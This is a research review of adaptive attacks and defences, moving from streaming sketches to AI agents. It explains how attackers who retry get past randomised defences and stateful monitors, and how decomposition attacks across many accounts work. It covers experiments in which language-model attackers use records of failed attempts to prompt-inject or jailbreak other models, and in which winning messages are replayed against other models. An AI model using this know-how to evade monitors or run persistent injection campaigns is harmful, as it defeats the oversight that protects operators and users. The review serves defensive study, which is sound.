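| One sample, noisy answers | √k/α² | 1,000,000 |
| New method of Gribelyuk and colleagues | √k/α + 1/α² | 20,000 |

The new method nearly matches a limit that other researchers had proved, so there is little room for improvement. The results have also been checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Replacing the secret for every question is safe but extremely wasteful. A defender who controls how much each answer reveals can use the same secret for much longer.

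### When attackers can undo their moves

Sketch switching works well for the bank if the true value can only grow. If customers can also withdraw money, an attacker can make the value jump between zero and a nonzero amount as often as they like, and each jump uses up a copy of the sketch.

Most algorithms that can handle withdrawals are linear sketches. They choose a random table of numbers A at the start and store only Ax, a much shorter list than the balances x. The bank's single running total is a linear sketch with one entry. Every linear sketch has blind spots, which are sets of balances that aren't all zero but for which Ax is zero. The random choice of A hides the blind spots from the attacker, but every answer reveals some information about where they are.

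Researchers have proved that every linear sketch has this weakness. To estimate the bank's measure even roughly against an adaptive attacker who can both deposit and withdraw, a linear sketch must store a number of entries proportional to the number of accounts, so it saves hardly any memory. In the proofs, the attacker learns enough of A from the answers to construct an input on which the sketch fails.

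An attacker may need to base very few questions on earlier answers. Woodruff and Zhou give an attack on sketches that simply report the squared length of the summary. The number of questions is proportional to the number of entries, and the attacker can write all but the last two in advance. If someone else had already asked the earlier questions and published the answers, a newcomer would need to ask only the last two.

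Many researchers suspected that every algorithm, linear or not, would need this much memory. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, proved them wrong with an algorithm that makes new random choices while the data are still arriving. It divides the balances into an old part z, from before some moment, and a new part q. An old sketch covers everything, while a new sketch with fresh random choices covers only q. The algorithm then combines three parts:

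1. An estimator adds the squared sizes of z and q. This is nearly right unless the two parts overlap in a particular way.

2. A corrector uses the old sketch to check the estimate and replaces it if it is wrong.

3. A learner uses each mistake to improve the algorithm's approximation of z, so that later estimates are better.

An attacker can learn about the old sketch when the corrector intervenes, but this can't happen very often, because each mistake reduces the squared error in the approximation of z by at least a fraction ε². At 10% accuracy (ε = 0.1), that is at least 1% per mistake, so about 1,400 mistakes reduce the error a millionfold. The old sketch therefore has to withstand only a limited number of revealing answers. In July, *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (2026) extended the approach to related measures.

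By November 2026, Gribelyuk and colleagues had reduced the memory to nearly what an algorithm needs when nobody is attacking it. They also showed how a single linear sketch of the usual size can safely answer about 1/ε² adaptive questions, where ε is the allowed error. Other researchers had already shown how to break one with about that many. For a 1% error, the limit is around 10,000 questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a defender would know roughly when to replace the sketch.

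### Attackers who can see inside

In all of these results, the attacker sees only the published answers. Woodruff and Zhou also discuss attackers who can see the algorithm's memory and its random choices after every step. Rounding the answers or adding noise to hide the signs doesn't help against these attackers, because they can read the signs directly. New random choices still help somewhat, since the attacker must send the next input before seeing them. But for the bank's problem and many similar ones, any algorithm that gives a good estimate against such an attacker needs memory proportional to the number of accounts.

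That limit assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power. Some algorithms remain safe against attackers with realistic computing power because finding a blind spot is computationally very hard, even for someone who can see the whole table A. One of them can tell whether only a few accounts have non-zero balances and, if so, recover those balances exactly. It needs no secret because its security depends on a problem that cryptographers already believe to be hard.

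Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also showed that an algorithm with a secret cryptographic key can count the number of different items in a stream with almost no extra memory, as long as the attacker sees only the answers and has limited computing time. Unlike the bank's signs, a good cryptographic key can affect a huge number of answers without becoming noticeably easier to guess.

### Random defences and persistent attackers

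Fresh random choices help streaming algorithms, but Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that adding randomness to machine-learning defences often backfires. They studied image classifiers whose defences add random noise to each picture. Their attacker submits the same picture again and again, hoping for one mistake. They call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

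Suppose a classifier draws new noise for each query and has a 99% chance of labelling a particular picture correctly. The chance that it labels the picture correctly 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the defender draws the noise once and reuses it, the classifier gives the same answer every time, so the chance stays at 99%.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using a defence called randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy versions of a picture and takes a vote. They classified 100,000 noisy versions of each test picture and grouped the results into votes of different sizes. Against an attacker who kept submitting the same picture, the version with fixed noise did better at every vote size, including the original defence's size of 100.

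In another test, attackers had full access to the classifier and could calculate which small changes to a picture were most likely to fool it. Fixing the noise made almost no difference to randomised smoothing once the vote included about five noisy versions, and a second defence also performed nearly the same with fixed noise. This suggests that the defences did not depend on randomness to work.

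The results for a third defence, DiffPure, were less clear. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to clean it up. Under attack, it labelled 88% of pictures correctly with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns it did as well as with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection came from the cleaning step. That seems right, but using a single fixed pattern still lowered accuracy by 21 percentage points, which is a large loss.

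Part of that gap may come from the attack rather than the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, advises attackers to look for inputs that work across a moderate number of random choices, because such inputs often work for new choices too. Alternating between two or three known patterns would probably not hinder an attacker who prepared for all of them very much.

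Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that randomness has some advantages. The mathematical guarantee of randomised smoothing no longer holds if the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it. Random answers can also confuse attackers who make small changes and watch for a response. But an attacker can often remove the confusion by repeating each question. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), a simulated attacker sent every probe five times and treated it as accepted only if the answer was the same each time. If a defender gives a random wrong answer 10% of the time, the chance of five wrong answers in a row is one in 100,000.

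Some later defences avoid this by making the distortion depend only on the input. *ADS-C* (2026) describes a defence against people who try to copy a classifier by collecting its answers. It slightly distorts the answers, but always in the same way for the same input, so asking again reveals nothing new. The disadvantage is that any mistake the distortion causes is also repeated every time. The method limits the total loss of accuracy in advance and concentrates the mistakes on inputs the original classifier was already unsure about.

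Streaming theory's advice to keep adding randomness and Lucas and colleagues' advice to avoid it can both be right, depending on how often a new random choice fails. If each choice has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing, an attacker who forces a million new choices has a 0.1% chance of success. If each has a 1% chance of failing, an attacker who forces 100 new choices has a 63% chance. Streaming algorithms can achieve failure rates as low as one in a billion at a practical scale, but nobody knows how to do this for image classifiers in general.

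### What carries over to AI agents

The proofs suggest that defenders should decide when to replace a secret by how many answers have depended on it, not just by its age. This is easy for random tokens, such as the markers around untrusted text or the hidden tokens that some injection detectors use. An operator can generate a new one for every message, rather than every session, with almost no overhead.

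Defenders can also make each answer less informative. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) tested seven language models and found that the number of questions an attacker needed was inversely proportional to the information revealed by each answer. Showing the model's reasoning or its internal probabilities revealed about half a bit more per question and cut the typical number of questions needed for a jailbreak from thousands to tens. If these findings hold, ordinary replies probably revealed less than a tenth of a bit each.

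A short standard refusal therefore makes sense, but it can't hide everything, because anyone who asks the charity's agent to make a payment can see whether the money arrives. Publishing the record later also gives only limited protection. If the charity updated its page once a month, strangers would have to write their messages without knowing how that month's other attempts had gone. But a large batch of answers to questions written in advance might still reveal nearly everything to the next attacker, as in the attack that needed only two adaptive questions.

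The randomness in an agent's replies gives persistent attackers new chances, just as noise in the image classifiers does. Making the agent always give the same reply to the same message would stop the simplest kind of repetition, which is resending an identical message until it works. But an attacker can add a space or change a word, and the agent might then respond differently. The image experiments don't show how much protection would remain against an attacker who varies the text.

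The comparison with streaming algorithms fails when the weakness lies in the model itself. The bank's signs are chosen at random, so new signs work just as well as the old ones, and an attacker can't predict them from the old ones. But a language model's tendency to follow certain planted instructions comes from its training, and a second model with similar training is likely to share it. An attack that works on the first model may therefore still work after a switch to the second.

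Streaming algorithms also have a guarantee that language models lack. They are very likely to be right on data fixed in advance, so an attacker has to learn something about the secret before doing any damage. A static attack on a language model, written by someone who has never seen any of the agent's replies, may work on the first attempt, in which case the defender had no secret to protect.

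## Proofs about monitors when blocked attackers can try again

Suppose the charity also gives £50 food vouchers to families in need, one per family, and lets its agent approve the applications. Each application may look fine by itself, but ten from the same family would leave nine other families without a voucher. An agent that judges each message alone can't enforce the limit. It needs a stateful monitor that can tell which applications come from the same family. Otherwise, the monitor could let one family collect ten vouchers by using ten email addresses, or refuse a legitimate application because it mistook two families in one building for a single family.

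Companies that sell access to language models have a similar problem with people who obtain a forbidden result in pieces, through separate requests that each look legitimate. A company could refuse the last piece if it knew which requests came from the same party, but attackers can use several accounts and combine the answers on their own computers. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works out how well any monitor can do when it can't tell which accounts belong together.

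### Why better recognition isn't enough

Suppose three accounts send a company three requests. The accounts might all belong to an attacker who combines the answers, or they might belong to three strangers with unrelated projects who happen to send exactly the same requests at the same times. The company sees the same thing in both cases, so its monitor treats both the same way. It either lets the attacker finish in the first case or blocks at least one innocent person in the second.

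A more capable monitor has the same difficulty, because any summary or suspicion score it calculates from the requests will also be the same in both cases. Even identifying a request's purpose perfectly doesn't reveal who will get the answer. Sun and colleagues therefore give the monitor in their proofs every other advantage, including the full history of requests, unlimited computing power and exact information about which harmful task each request could serve.

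### The trade-off with one attempt

Suppose the attacker gets one attempt at each step of a task, and some honest users ask for the same things. If the monitor can't tell the attacker's request from the honest ones, it can be sure of stopping a step only by blocking all of them. It needs to stop just one step per task, so it should choose the step with the fewest matching honest requests. Adding up these smallest numbers across all the tasks gives D, the number of honest requests the monitor must block to stop every task. If the company allows it to block only B honest requests on average, the attacker's lowest possible success rate, meaning the chance of completing the least protected task, is

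max(0, 1 − B/D)

The monitor can achieve this rate by making one random choice at the start. With probability B/D it blocks every request for the chosen steps, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

In the paper's balanced test, 91 tasks had 365 steps in total, with one matching honest request for each step. D was therefore 91, and reducing the attacker's success to zero meant blocking 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 24.93%. If the company would block only 1% of honest requests, the attacker would still succeed about 96% of the time.

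*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) had already proved a similar result for monitors that protect image classifiers by looking for suspiciously similar queries. Reducing such a monitor's false alarms also lowers the highest detection rate it can reach.

The trade-off improves greatly if honest users return under accounts that the monitor recognises, because it can then trust familiar accounts and block new ones. In a larger test with 11,393 honest requests, Sun and colleagues calculated what share of them the monitor had to block to stop every one-attempt attack. The share was about 0.8% when the honest requests for each step came from one stable, recognisable source, and 17.5% when honest users also arrived through new accounts. The charity is probably closer to the second case, since most families apply only once.

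### What more attempts change

Even in the favourable case, most of the protection disappears when attackers can retry. When the monitor may block at most 1% of honest requests, attackers' calculated success rate is zero with one attempt per step, 37% with two and 92% with sixteen.

The earlier formula for repeated tries describes an attacker with one thing to achieve. An attacker who needs several steps, with up to R attempts at each, succeeds with a probability equal to the product, over all the required steps, of

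1 − (1 − r)^R

Here r is the chance that a single attempt at the step gets through when the attacker uses the approach that works best. For three steps with r = 0.3, the results are:

| Attempts per step | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 92% |

Requiring three steps instead of one helps a lot if attackers get one attempt, but very little if they get ten. Making one step very difficult is more useful. If r were 1% for one of the three steps, an attacker with ten attempts per step would succeed only 9% of the time. But protection against unlimited attempts requires a step with r = 0. If the attacker's requests look just like honest ones, that means refusing the step to everyone.

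This formula, like the earlier one, assumes that attempts are independent, which is reasonable if the attacker opens a new account each time and the monitor keeps a separate record for each. A monitor that compared accounts could become stricter after every block, which would lower r, but it would also become stricter with honest users who wanted the same thing.

The harm from retries also depends on how the company counts false blocks. In Sun and colleagues' model, honest users also try again after a refusal, so a monitor that refuses a step consistently may block each of them several times. The 37% and 92% figures count all of those refusals. If the company instead counts the honest tasks that never get an answer, the best possible trade-off stays the same however many attempts people get. That seems a better measure for the charity, because a family that applies five times and gets five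 refusals has lost only one voucher. By this measure, a monitor can withstand retries if it refuses consistently, but it still has to turn away as many honest users as it would without retries.

The attacker also learns more from each decision than the company does. An attacker whose request gets through has the answer and knows that the approach works. An attacker who is blocked can try something else. When the company blocks someone, it doesn't find out whether that person was an attacker or an honest customer, so it can't tell whether to become stricter or more lenient.

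Sun and colleagues measured this advantage across 3,072 simulated settings in which the defences stayed the same. An attacker who always used one approach had a median success rate of 47.2%. One who used a standard learning method to choose among approaches, seeing only whether each attempt was allowed or blocked, reached 99.4%. Knowing in advance how often each approach would work raised this only to 99.8%.

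### How real monitors performed

The main experiment used the same 91 programming tasks, 365 steps and 11,393 matching honest requests, along with a large amount of unrelated traffic. A monitor counted as usable if it blocked at most 1% of the matching honest requests and at most 0.5% of the unrelated ones. Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including one with no defence and one with exact information about what each request provided.

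On 20 task families, the best usable monitor lowered attackers' success only from 100% to 97.6%, even when they had one attempt per step. On 11 families the defences had not seen before, when matching honest requests were most common, every usable policy let at least 99% of attacks succeed with one attempt and all attacks succeed with two. Monitors did better when such requests were rare. Against the best usable one, attackers then succeeded 40% of the time with one attempt and 84% with five.

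Poorly chosen settings explain only part of this failure. When Sun and colleagues chose each monitor's threshold using the 11 test families themselves, the lowest attacker success rate within the 1% limit was still 96%. Reducing it to zero required blocking 65% of the matching honest requests.

The results for policies with exact information show what ordinary monitors are missing:

| Information available to the policy | Attack success | Honest requests blocked |
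|---|---|---|
| What each request provides, with one shared record for all users | 0% | 22% |
| What each request provides, with a separate record for each account | 100% | 0% |
| What each request provides and who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The experiment is weaker evidence than the proofs. The monitors that used a general language model to judge requests all used the same small one, with about two billion parameters, so a stronger model might recognise more attacks. Public data also don't show who combines answers from different accounts, so Sun and colleagues had to construct the honest requests and decide how to group them. Their results show what happens if attackers look like honest users, but don't measure how often real attackers look that way.

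### Making new identities costly

If every account belonged to a known person, a monitor could keep one record per person and come close to the last row of the table. Most online platforms try to verify accounts by texting a code, but *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes a thriving market for these verifications. *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* (Min, 2025) reports prices as low as 8 cents.

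*Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) gives recent average prices of $0.26 per verification in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. At those prices, the attacker in the three-step example could make ten attempts at each step, with a new account for every attempt, for at most $7.80 in the United States or $3.00 in the United Kingdom. That would hardly discourage them. A price high enough to deter someone hoping to steal thousands of pounds would also keep out many honest users.

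The real cost can be even lower because one phone number may verify several accounts. Using prices from 2013–2014, Maleki and colleagues estimated that a defender who ignored this would overstate the attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. At the higher of two prices for SIM cards, a limit of three accounts per number removed the attacker's saving without raising the price for someone with one account. An extra charge on every account would have removed only part of the saving and made an honest account 2.3 times as expensive. However, the three-account limit could exclude a large family that shares one phone.

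A one-off cost also matters less the longer an account lasts. An account bought for 26 cents that lasts a year costs half a cent a week. In *Beyond Identity Creation*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) propose requiring every account to complete a new calculation in each period by a common deadline. The calculation takes a minimum amount of time, and attackers can't do it in advance or share it between accounts. In their measurements, one processor core could keep only one account active per period, compared with about 80,000 when each account only had to send a signed message.

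The computing time would still cost less than one cent per account per month, so the scheme mainly limits how many accounts an attacker can run at once. That would seriously hinder an attacker who needs thousands of active accounts, but not one who needs thirty. Frequent checks also inconvenience honest users, a problem that *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) raises about its own method for verifying that a visitor to a website is an AI agent.

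Identity is even harder to establish when the customers are AI agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that proofs based on a person's body or social connections don't work for software that its operator can copy at almost no cost. It suggests relying on statements from operators or on deposits instead, but says no current standard guarantees that AI agents are distinct.

### Identity without surveillance

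Reliable identity checks can exclude the people a service is meant to help. Families who need food vouchers may not have a passport or phone contract, and some may be afraid to give their names. *AI Identity* (2026) suggests researching systems that require strong credentials only for high-risk decisions. For example, a charity could answer questions from anyone and ask for proof of identity only before it issues a voucher.

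The proof can keep the person anonymous. *πCreds* (2026) describes credentials that confirm a fact from a source such as a bank or government website while keeping the underlying data private. Other systems can add anonymous limits on how often someone uses a credential and ways to cancel it. With a suitable credential, the charity could allow one application per family without learning the family's name. But people may be able to manipulate the original data, so a valid credential can still be misleading.

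A company could also try to link accounts by comparing what people write, without asking them for anything. Pham, Sheils and colleagues tested this in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026). They compared conversations sent through services that hide the user's identity with earlier conversations from known users. They identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of the users in a small group of programmers and for up to about 10% of general chat users. With the same setting, they also wrongly matched up to 10% of the people who were not in the earlier records.

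Those results are worrying for privacy but not good enough for security, because many attackers would escape and a 10% rate of mistaken matches among newcomers could lead to far more false blocks than Sun and colleagues' 1% limit allows. Rewriting the messages to hide their writers' style made little difference, so people with good reasons to want privacy would have trouble protecting it.

### Limiting what requests can achieve

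Knowing who sent a request matters less if the service limits what any request can do. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor that checks each action an agent proposes against a policy and a record of the agent's earlier actions. The monitor also counts how often the agent has used each permission. The charity could use such a monitor to let its agent send one voucher for each case that a social worker has approved, so ten emails about the same case would still produce only one voucher, whoever wrote them.

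Tying permissions to a purpose leaves part of the checking to the people who grant them. If the social worker approves a false case, the monitor will allow the voucher. A very narrow policy can also block honest requests that nobody expected, such as a replacement for a lost voucher. But the charity can correct a written rule much more easily than it can find out which of forty email addresses belong to the same person.

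Delayed checking can give the defender the information it doesn't get from just allowing or blocking a request. If the charity holds a payment to a new bank account for three days and phones the supplier, it can find out whether the request was genuine before the money leaves, then use the answer to improve its monitor. The delay also slows down attackers who wait for each result before trying again, though it doesn't stop them from sending many requests at once.

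This works only if the action can wait. A family that needs food today can't wait three days for a voucher, and checking afterwards can't recover private information that the agent has already sent to a stranger. The charity could therefore delay large payments but issue small vouchers immediately and accept a few losses.

Companies can also control how people use the answers. The perfect policy in the table depended on where the answers ended up. A company that writes software for customers could come closer to that policy by running the code only in its own closed workspace, where it can inspect the finished program as well as the separate parts. The charity could pay a supermarket directly instead of emailing a code that people can resell. These measures make the service less useful to honest customers, who may want to take their work elsewhere or choose a different shop, and they let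 the company see more of what its customers do.

### When monitors have enough to go on

Monitors can work well when a single conversation contains all the information needed to detect an attack. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that a separate model trained to look for harmful intent across a whole conversation reduced attack success by 51.2%.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 simulated conversations between users, agents and tools. A monitor that read the conversation so far and judged the agent's latest action detected 94% of harmful tasks that users had spread over several requests and 99.7% of prompt injections. These rates allowed for false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations, ten times Sun and colleagues' limit for matching honest requests. Another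 monitor, which read the same conversations but judged the combined purpose of the requests, did about as well as chance at distinguishing successful prompt injections from harmless conversations.

Even the better monitor often mistimed its first alarm when a harmful task was spread over several requests. The alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack only 43% of the time, mostly because it came too early, compared with 95% for prompt injections. On most of the models tested, monitors of this type also raised alarms in 28–48% of conversations in which the agent refused the harmful request. Pramod and colleagues describe monitoring as a form of surveillance and count these unnecessary interruptions among its drawbacks. They tested only static attacks, so the results don't show how well the monitors would work against someone trying to evade them.

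Monitors can also find some attacks that involve several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built one that groups similar requests from different users as they arrive and has a language model examine suspicious groups. When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1, it detected 65.8% of attacks while blocking 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that examined one conversation at a time detected 55% at the same false-block rate. An attack counted as detected if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, so an attacker who tried again might still have succeeded.

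Brown and colleagues also had six testers, who knew the monitor's design, attack successive versions of it for two months. Unexpectedly, the monitor helped catch ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same attack under different accounts. Strangers who copy ideas from the charity's public page would probably leave similar traces, and the monitor could block their messages without determining whether they came from one person or forty. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who work hard enough to hide the similarities can still get through.

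## Experiments that give or deny attackers the record of past attempts

Strangers who copy from the charity's page leave traces that a monitor can look for, but copying may also make them better at fooling the agent. Experimenters can measure the improvement by giving two groups of attackers the same number of attempts and showing only one group the record of past attempts. Jain and colleagues ran the clearest test of this kind, using language models as both attackers and defenders.

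### Fifteen attempts at 21 scenarios

Each of their 21 scenarios gives the defending model a job, lets the attacker write part of the material, and sets a rule for who wins. In one scenario, the model drafts replies to support tickets and the attacker writes one of the tickets. In another, the model decides whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker writes the authors' response to the reviewers. The attacker wins if the model accepts a paper that scored too low. A program applies the rules, so the results don't depend on anyone's opinion of how harmful an answer is.

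Jain and colleagues give the attacker up to 15 attempts at a scenario. They call this series of attempts a battle, and it ends at the first success. After each failure, the attacker sees its own earlier messages, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring program. The defender sees only the latest message, like an email agent with no memory of previous senders.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Each pairing of models fought five battles in every scenario, for a total of 945, and attackers won 108. The table shows the share of battles attackers had won after a given number of attempts.

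| Attempts | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro | All battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A test that stopped after one attempt would have found no weakness in two of the three models. Attackers were still winning new battles when they ran out of attempts.

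Learning explains only part of this rise, because even an attacker who learns nothing would win more often with fifteen attempts than with one. If every attempt had the same 0.3% chance of success as the first, attackers would be expected to win 4.7% of battles, less than half the actual figure. But the 0.3% estimate is unreliable because it is based on only three wins, and an attacker with fourteen attempts left may use the first to explore. Jain and colleagues also revised their scenarios partly to let attacks succeed over several rounds, which makes a low first-round figure less surprising.

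### The same attempts without the record

The control experiment separates the effect of learning from past attempts from the effect of simply trying again. It used three scenarios: a code reviewer that should reject a vulnerable program, an assistant that lists tasks from a meeting transcript and must leave out a certain account number, and a coding assistant that can see a previous user's password. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each played both attacker and defender. One group of attackers saw their earlier attempts, the replies and the scoring feedback, while the other group saw none of these. Attackers in both groups had up to 15 attempts per battle.

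Attackers with the record won 13 of 36 battles, and attackers without it won none of 36. If the record made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 15,000 such experiments. In two of the 13 wins, the code reviewer was arguably right to approve the program, because the attacker had repaired it. Without those two wins, the result is 11 of 36 against none.

Attackers without a record won none of their 36 battles, but that is too few battles to conclude that they never win. The 95% confidence interval for their win rate runs up to 9.6%. If attempts were independent, a 9.6% win rate per battle would be about 0.7% per attempt, still enough for a large group of persistent attackers to get through eventually.

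Every battle ended at the first success, so the winning attackers had learned entirely from failures. The fortieth stranger on the charity's page also has only failed attempts to learn from. A defender who publishes only failed attacks may still be helping the next attacker a great deal.

The benefit of having the record depended heavily on which model was attacking. With the record, Opus 4.6 won 11 of its 18 battles, and GPT-5.4 won two of 18. Jain and colleagues note that a model's own refusals can limit it as an attacker, so the difference may not be due only to skill.

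The control probably also overstates how much a public log would help a crowd. A model that can't see its earlier attempts may send much the same message fifteen times, whereas forty strangers who had never seen the log would try different ideas. Even the three models' approaches differed in the main experiment. Opus 4.6 won 13 of 15 battles against the code reviewer and none of 15 against a shopkeeper in a game, while GPT-5.4 won none against the reviewer and eight against the shopkeeper.

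There are other reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. The control covered only three scenarios, and developers have since replaced all the models with stronger ones. The defenders also had no real tools, so attackers won by getting a forbidden answer, such as an account number in a list of tasks, rather than by moving money.

### Do other experiments agree?

Other experiments also find that a record helps attackers, but usually by less. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to plant text in the material that an agent reads while working on a task. The attacker could plant up to three texts per task and adjust the later ones to the agent's behaviour. Against a small open model, it succeeded in 38.8% of 1,187 cases with full feedback and 29.6% with none. Hiding only its earlier texts reduced success to 35.8%, and hiding only the agent's later behaviour reduced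 it to 36.8%. Either kind of information alone apparently provides much of the benefit of having both.

A gap of nine percentage points is far smaller than the gap between 13 of 36 and zero. Three attempts give an attacker less opportunity to learn than fifteen, and this attacker had already practised extensively in training. It succeeded in nearly a third of cases without any record, so the record had less room to improve its success rate.

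Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also gave the attacker a history from unrelated tasks instead of its own, and its success rate fell only to 36.0%. Comparing this with the result for attackers with no feedback doesn't show how much the borrowed history helped, because those attackers also couldn't see what the agent was doing.

In *Reject, Remember, Retry*, Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a jailbreak attacker that deletes a failed exchange from the conversation and tries again. Against older models, it reached about half of its goals when it kept a note of why each attempt had failed, but only a little over a third when it forgot. Telling the forgetful attacker only why each attempt was rejected closed most of that gap.

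*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that an attacker with an organised memory of past attacks succeeded on 93.3% of goals, compared with 72.0% without it. The attacker without memory also needed about twice as many attempts per success. When memories were picked at random, the success rate was 78.7%, so an attacker has to find the relevant parts of a long record to get most of the benefit.

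The evidence that learning matters less comes from studies that break attacks down into parts. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods for jailbreaking a model over several messages. Reducing the limit from 50 exchanges to 10, along with other restrictions on retries, cut one method's success on GPT-5 from 81% to 46% and left another's almost unchanged at about 24%. Much of some methods' reported success therefore comes from persistence. When the number of exchanges was fixed, the way a method wrote its messages mattered most, and its rules for revising failed ones brought only moderate gains. Reading replies may still matter, because the two strongest methods wrote each new message based on the conversation so far.

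*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested much newer models and found that most successful jailbreaks came early. For one method, which tries many variants and prunes them, 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 came at the first step. By contrast, only three of 108 wins in Jain and colleagues' battles came in the first round. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1 didn't revise its messages at all.

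Jailbreaks and injections are different tasks, and Jain and colleagues chose scenarios in which success could take time. Early successes are also to be expected when some targets are much easier than others. Even so, the results for Fable 5 are a reason not to assume that every attacker improves steadily with every reply, and hiding the record of past attempts does not stop an attack that works on the first message.

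### Giving attackers false feedback

A defender who has to answer an attacker can try to make the answers misleading. Automated attackers often use a separate language model, called a judge, to score each reply and decide what to try next. *D-Judge* (2026) describes a defence that rewords a model's replies, while keeping their meaning, to try to make the judge's scores wrong.

Against the strongest attack tested, the defence reduced the success rate from 72.2% to 17.0%, even when the attacker warned its judge that replies might have been reworded. Part of that improvement came from attackers who stopped because the judge had wrongly scored their attempts as successful. Simply continuing after a perfect score nearly doubled the attackers' success rate to 30.8%, but false feedback still kept it below half of the 73.0% they achieved without the defence.

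This approach suits a chatbot better than the charity's agent, because an attacker who wants an invoice paid can check a bank balance instead of relying on a judge.

### When the defender remembers too

Jain and colleagues also let the defender keep the record. Opus 4.6 attacked all three models in three scenarios: the meeting transcript, the password and the conference paper. The defender remembered earlier attempts in half of the battles and started afresh at each attempt in the other half. The attacker was told either that each attempt was a new session or that all attempts were part of one continuing conversation, whether or not this was true. The table shows how many battles the attacker won.

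| Attacker's instructions | Defender starts afresh | Defender remembers |
|---|---|---|
| A new session each time | 31 of 54 (57%) | 17 of 54 (31%) |
| One continuing conversation | 2 of 54 (4%) | 8 of 54 (15%) |

When the attacker was told "a new session each time", giving the defender memory cut the attacker's wins from 31 to 17. Comparing 31 with eight, the two cases in which the attacker's instructions were true, doesn't isolate the effect of memory because the instructions changed too. The new instructions alone reduced wins from 31 to two against a defender with no memory. With those instructions, the attacker won more often when the defender remembered (eight wins) than when it didn't (two).

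The figure of 17 also has a weakness, because those attackers wrongly believed that the defender had forgotten their earlier attempts. Attackers who knew that the defender remembered, and had good instructions for that situation, might have won more often.

Nearly all of the improvement also came from one scenario, the meeting transcript, where memory reduced the attacker's wins from 13 of 18 to one. Wins fell only from 13 to 11 for the password and stayed at five for the conference paper. Seeing a series of similar requests may help a model notice that someone wants a particular account number, but it apparently helps much less when the model gives away a password while trying to be helpful with code.

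Memory can even make an agent less safe. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 40.0% of the time on agents with no memory of earlier attacks, 6.2% on agents that remembered attacks failing, and 81.2% on agents that remembered attacks succeeding. If the charity's agent has paid one false invoice and its memory lists the payment as normal business, the next false invoice may look more normal. An operator who discovers a successful attack therefore needs to correct the agent's memory as well as recover the money.

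The attacker may also be able to edit the defender's record of past attempts. Many companies that sell access to a model let the customer's software send the conversation history with each request. Novikova and colleagues' attacker deleted refusals from this history while keeping its own notes on them. The researchers suggest that companies store a record of refused requests on their own servers, where the customer can't delete it.

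### Copying an attack that worked

Anyone can copy a message that worked, which takes less effort than learning from failures. To test how well copying works, Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 battles that attackers had won, unchanged and in order, three times against each of the three models. The defender again started afresh for every message.

On the model they had originally beaten, the messages worked in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%). On the other two models, they worked in 44 of 372 (11.8%). The 95% intervals are roughly 58–76% and 7–17%, so the difference is not in doubt, but the average for other models conceals a strong asymmetry:

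| Messages that had beaten | Success on Opus 4.6 | Success on GPT-5.4 | Success on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 69% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 5% | 74% |

Messages that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, about as often as on GPT-5.4 itself. Messages that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only six of 114 trials. The overall success rate on other models, 11.8%, is low partly because 38 of the 62 battles were wins against Gemini, and those messages rarely worked elsewhere. Messages from the other 24 battles worked on other models 24% of the time.

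Attacks that beat a more resistant model don't always work on a less resistant one, though. Opus 4.6 lost the fewest battles overall, but messages that beat it rarely beat Gemini, probably because the two models have different weaknesses. In a follow-up with 60 battles per model, Opus 4.6 as the attacker won 38 password battles against another copy of itself and 12 against Gemini. In the conference scenario, it won none against Opus 4.6 and 47 against Gemini.

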